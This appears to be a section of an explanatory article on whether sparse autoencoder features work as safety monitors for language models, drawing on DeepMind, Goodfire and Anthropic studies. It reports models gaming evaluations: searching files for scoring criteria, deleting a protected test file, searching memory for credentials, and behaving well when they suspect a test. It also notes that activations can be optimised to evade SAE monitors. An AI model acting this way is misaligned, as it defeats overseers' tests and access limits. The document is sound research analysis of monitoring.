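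The monitor has no label for text outside its seven topics, so it assigns inserted jokes and small talk to one of the seven, usually "general news". These mistakes could often be detected by the monitor's low confidence. But when the convolutional network took each token's strongest features as input, it was about as confident on the insertions as on real content, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.51 for the larger.

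#### Personal data in real messages

The most favourable result comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a monitor that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire could not train its probes on customers' data for privacy reasons, so it used synthetic messages. Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model, and the probes classify Llama's activations token by token.

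Classifiers on SAE features transferred to real messages considerably better than classifiers on the original activations, and Rakuten deployed them. They also beat attention probes, which combine information from several tokens. But a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found about as many complete items as the SAE classifiers, and did better when partial matches counted.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differed from DeepMind's. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, the SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the activations, and each token needed its own label. Many messages were also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. On the synthetic data, the SAE probes had no advantage when all the text was in English.

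The choice of classifier may have contributed too. Goodfire used a random forest on the SAE features and a different decision-tree method on the activations. Decision trees usually split on one input number at a time. This suits features that each respond to one concept better than it suits the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which doesn't have this problem, and chose the best classifier for each type of input. But the classifier that does best on synthetic messages may not transfer best to real ones.

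These customers also had no particular reason to hide their addresses from the monitor. Someone attempting a jailbreak has a reason to disguise the harmful request, so the monitor's success at Rakuten is weak evidence that it would catch jailbreaks.

### SAE features in safety audits

Before releasing a model, developers increasingly examine its internal activity as well as its behaviour. They report the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards describe using SAE features as steering directions and to select transcripts for review.

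#### Steering against test awareness

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) addresses the worry that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. In 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, and more than 80% of the time it said it suspected a test. Anthropic then suppressed ten SAE features one at a time, including ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". It also suppressed four vectors made from contrasting prompts, which don't depend on an SAE.

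Suppressing each of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Ten random SAE features at the same strength reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehaviour, so the disturbance alone can't explain the results. In another set of scenarios, about financial crimes, suppressing the test-related directions caused no misbehaviour.

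Anthropic measured the steered model's behavior instead of interpreting the SAE's encoding of steered activations, so its conclusion avoids most of the problems with such interpretation. The conclusion still depends on what the steering directions represent, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of them might combine awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well.

The same features would make a poor monitor. On 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, four of these features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Suppressing a feature can change the model's behaviour even if the feature explains little of the ordinary variation in that behaviour.

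#### Searching training transcripts

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes using SAE features to search transcripts from the model's training. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They flagged a transcript if a feature's maximum activation was above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

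In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on. In another, a feature for guilt and shame was active as the model emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them.

Much of the sorting involved features that had fired correctly. A deception feature should also fire when the model reads about deception or writes a story with a dishonest character. Even a perfectly faithful SAE would raise these alarms, and every feature added to the search brings more.

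Steering experiments showed that a feature's name may not reveal its effect. In one transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials while an "unsafe and risky code" feature was active. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model didn't consider the search and worked by ordinary means. When Anthropic strengthened it, the model often refused to continue. The search became less common either way. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. A monitor therefore can't determine from the feature's activity alone whether the model is about to act or to refuse.

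Anthropic trained the SAE on one snapshot of the model but analysed several early versions, and found that the effects of individual features often changed during training. A fixed threshold on the same feature could therefore mean different things in different versions. The same risk applies to any SAE used on a fine-tuned model.

#### A second instrument

Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe individual activations in words. It is half of a natural language autoencoder. The other half rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards an accurate reconstruction. As with an SAE, an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include made-up details, and gives more weight to concepts that recur across several tokens.

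The two methods disagreed about one transcript, in which the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to change. At roughly 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer described thoughts about being graded, but the researchers found no SAE feature for such thoughts. They trusted the verbalizer and suspected the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

That is plausible, but the task's instructions mentioned rewards, so the verbalizer might have inferred from the context that grading was relevant. The same mistake could recur at many tokens. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness affected the model's actions. A linear probe trained to separate thoughts about grading from mere mentions of it would be a useful third check, though it could also make errors. In a related test, a probe for awareness of evaluations agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

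### Discovery, triage and sole reliance

How much evidence a monitor needs depends on what happens when it is wrong.

**Discovery** means using features to suggest what to investigate. The question-mark feature in the DeepMind study is a good example, because anyone could confirm the problem by looking at the data. A wrong suggestion wastes time but does little other harm if someone checks it without relying on the SAE. Reading the text may be enough to check a suggestion about the text, but checking a suggestion about the cause of the model's behaviour should include suppressing the feature and comparing the effect with that of suppressing random features.

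Here too, SAEs need to be compared with simpler methods. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it, with SAEs among the available techniques. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe can reveal the same flaws in a dataset that SAEs do. There is good evidence that SAEs can suggest useful hypotheses, but much less evidence that they do so better than simpler tools.

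**Triage** means using SAE features to decide which cases people review first. An SAE should be evaluated by how many more problems reviewers find with its help for the same amount of reviewing. Suppose people can read 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts. If they find 70 bad transcripts when a linear probe selects all 1,000, but 85 when the probe and the SAE select 500 each, the SAE is worth using even if it does worse than the probe on its own.

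Reviewers also need to check transcripts that the monitor did not flag. But if they read a random 1,000 out of 100,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong, there could still be up to about 300 bad ones among the rest, at 95% confidence. For rare problems, planting known cases and counting how many the monitor catches is more informative. These cases should include the unusual conditions that matter, such as new jailbreaks, steering or a recent round of fine-tuning.

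**Sole reliance** means treating the absence of an alarm as a reason to let something proceed. Using a monitor this way requires a measured miss rate for each kind of unusual input. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of harmful cases of one kind, evaluators need about 300 independent examples with no misses. The monitor should also do at least as well as a dense probe on the same cases, and evaluators should repeat the test whenever the model or the SAE changes.

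None of these studies provides such evidence for an SAE monitor. The DeepMind results suggest the opposite for harmful intent, and the Rakuten results concern users who aren't trying to evade detection. People or training processes can also optimise activations to escape SAE-based monitors, so a low miss rate on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee a low miss rate against an adversary. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that its features revealed, but it never trained the model directly on the features' activity.

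If the concept is known and labelled examples are available, a dense linear probe is a better starting point than an SAE. Mallagundla and Patel note that Goodfire itself recently advised against using an SAE in this situation. An SAE can still run alongside the probe, and cases where the two disagree are good candidates for human review.
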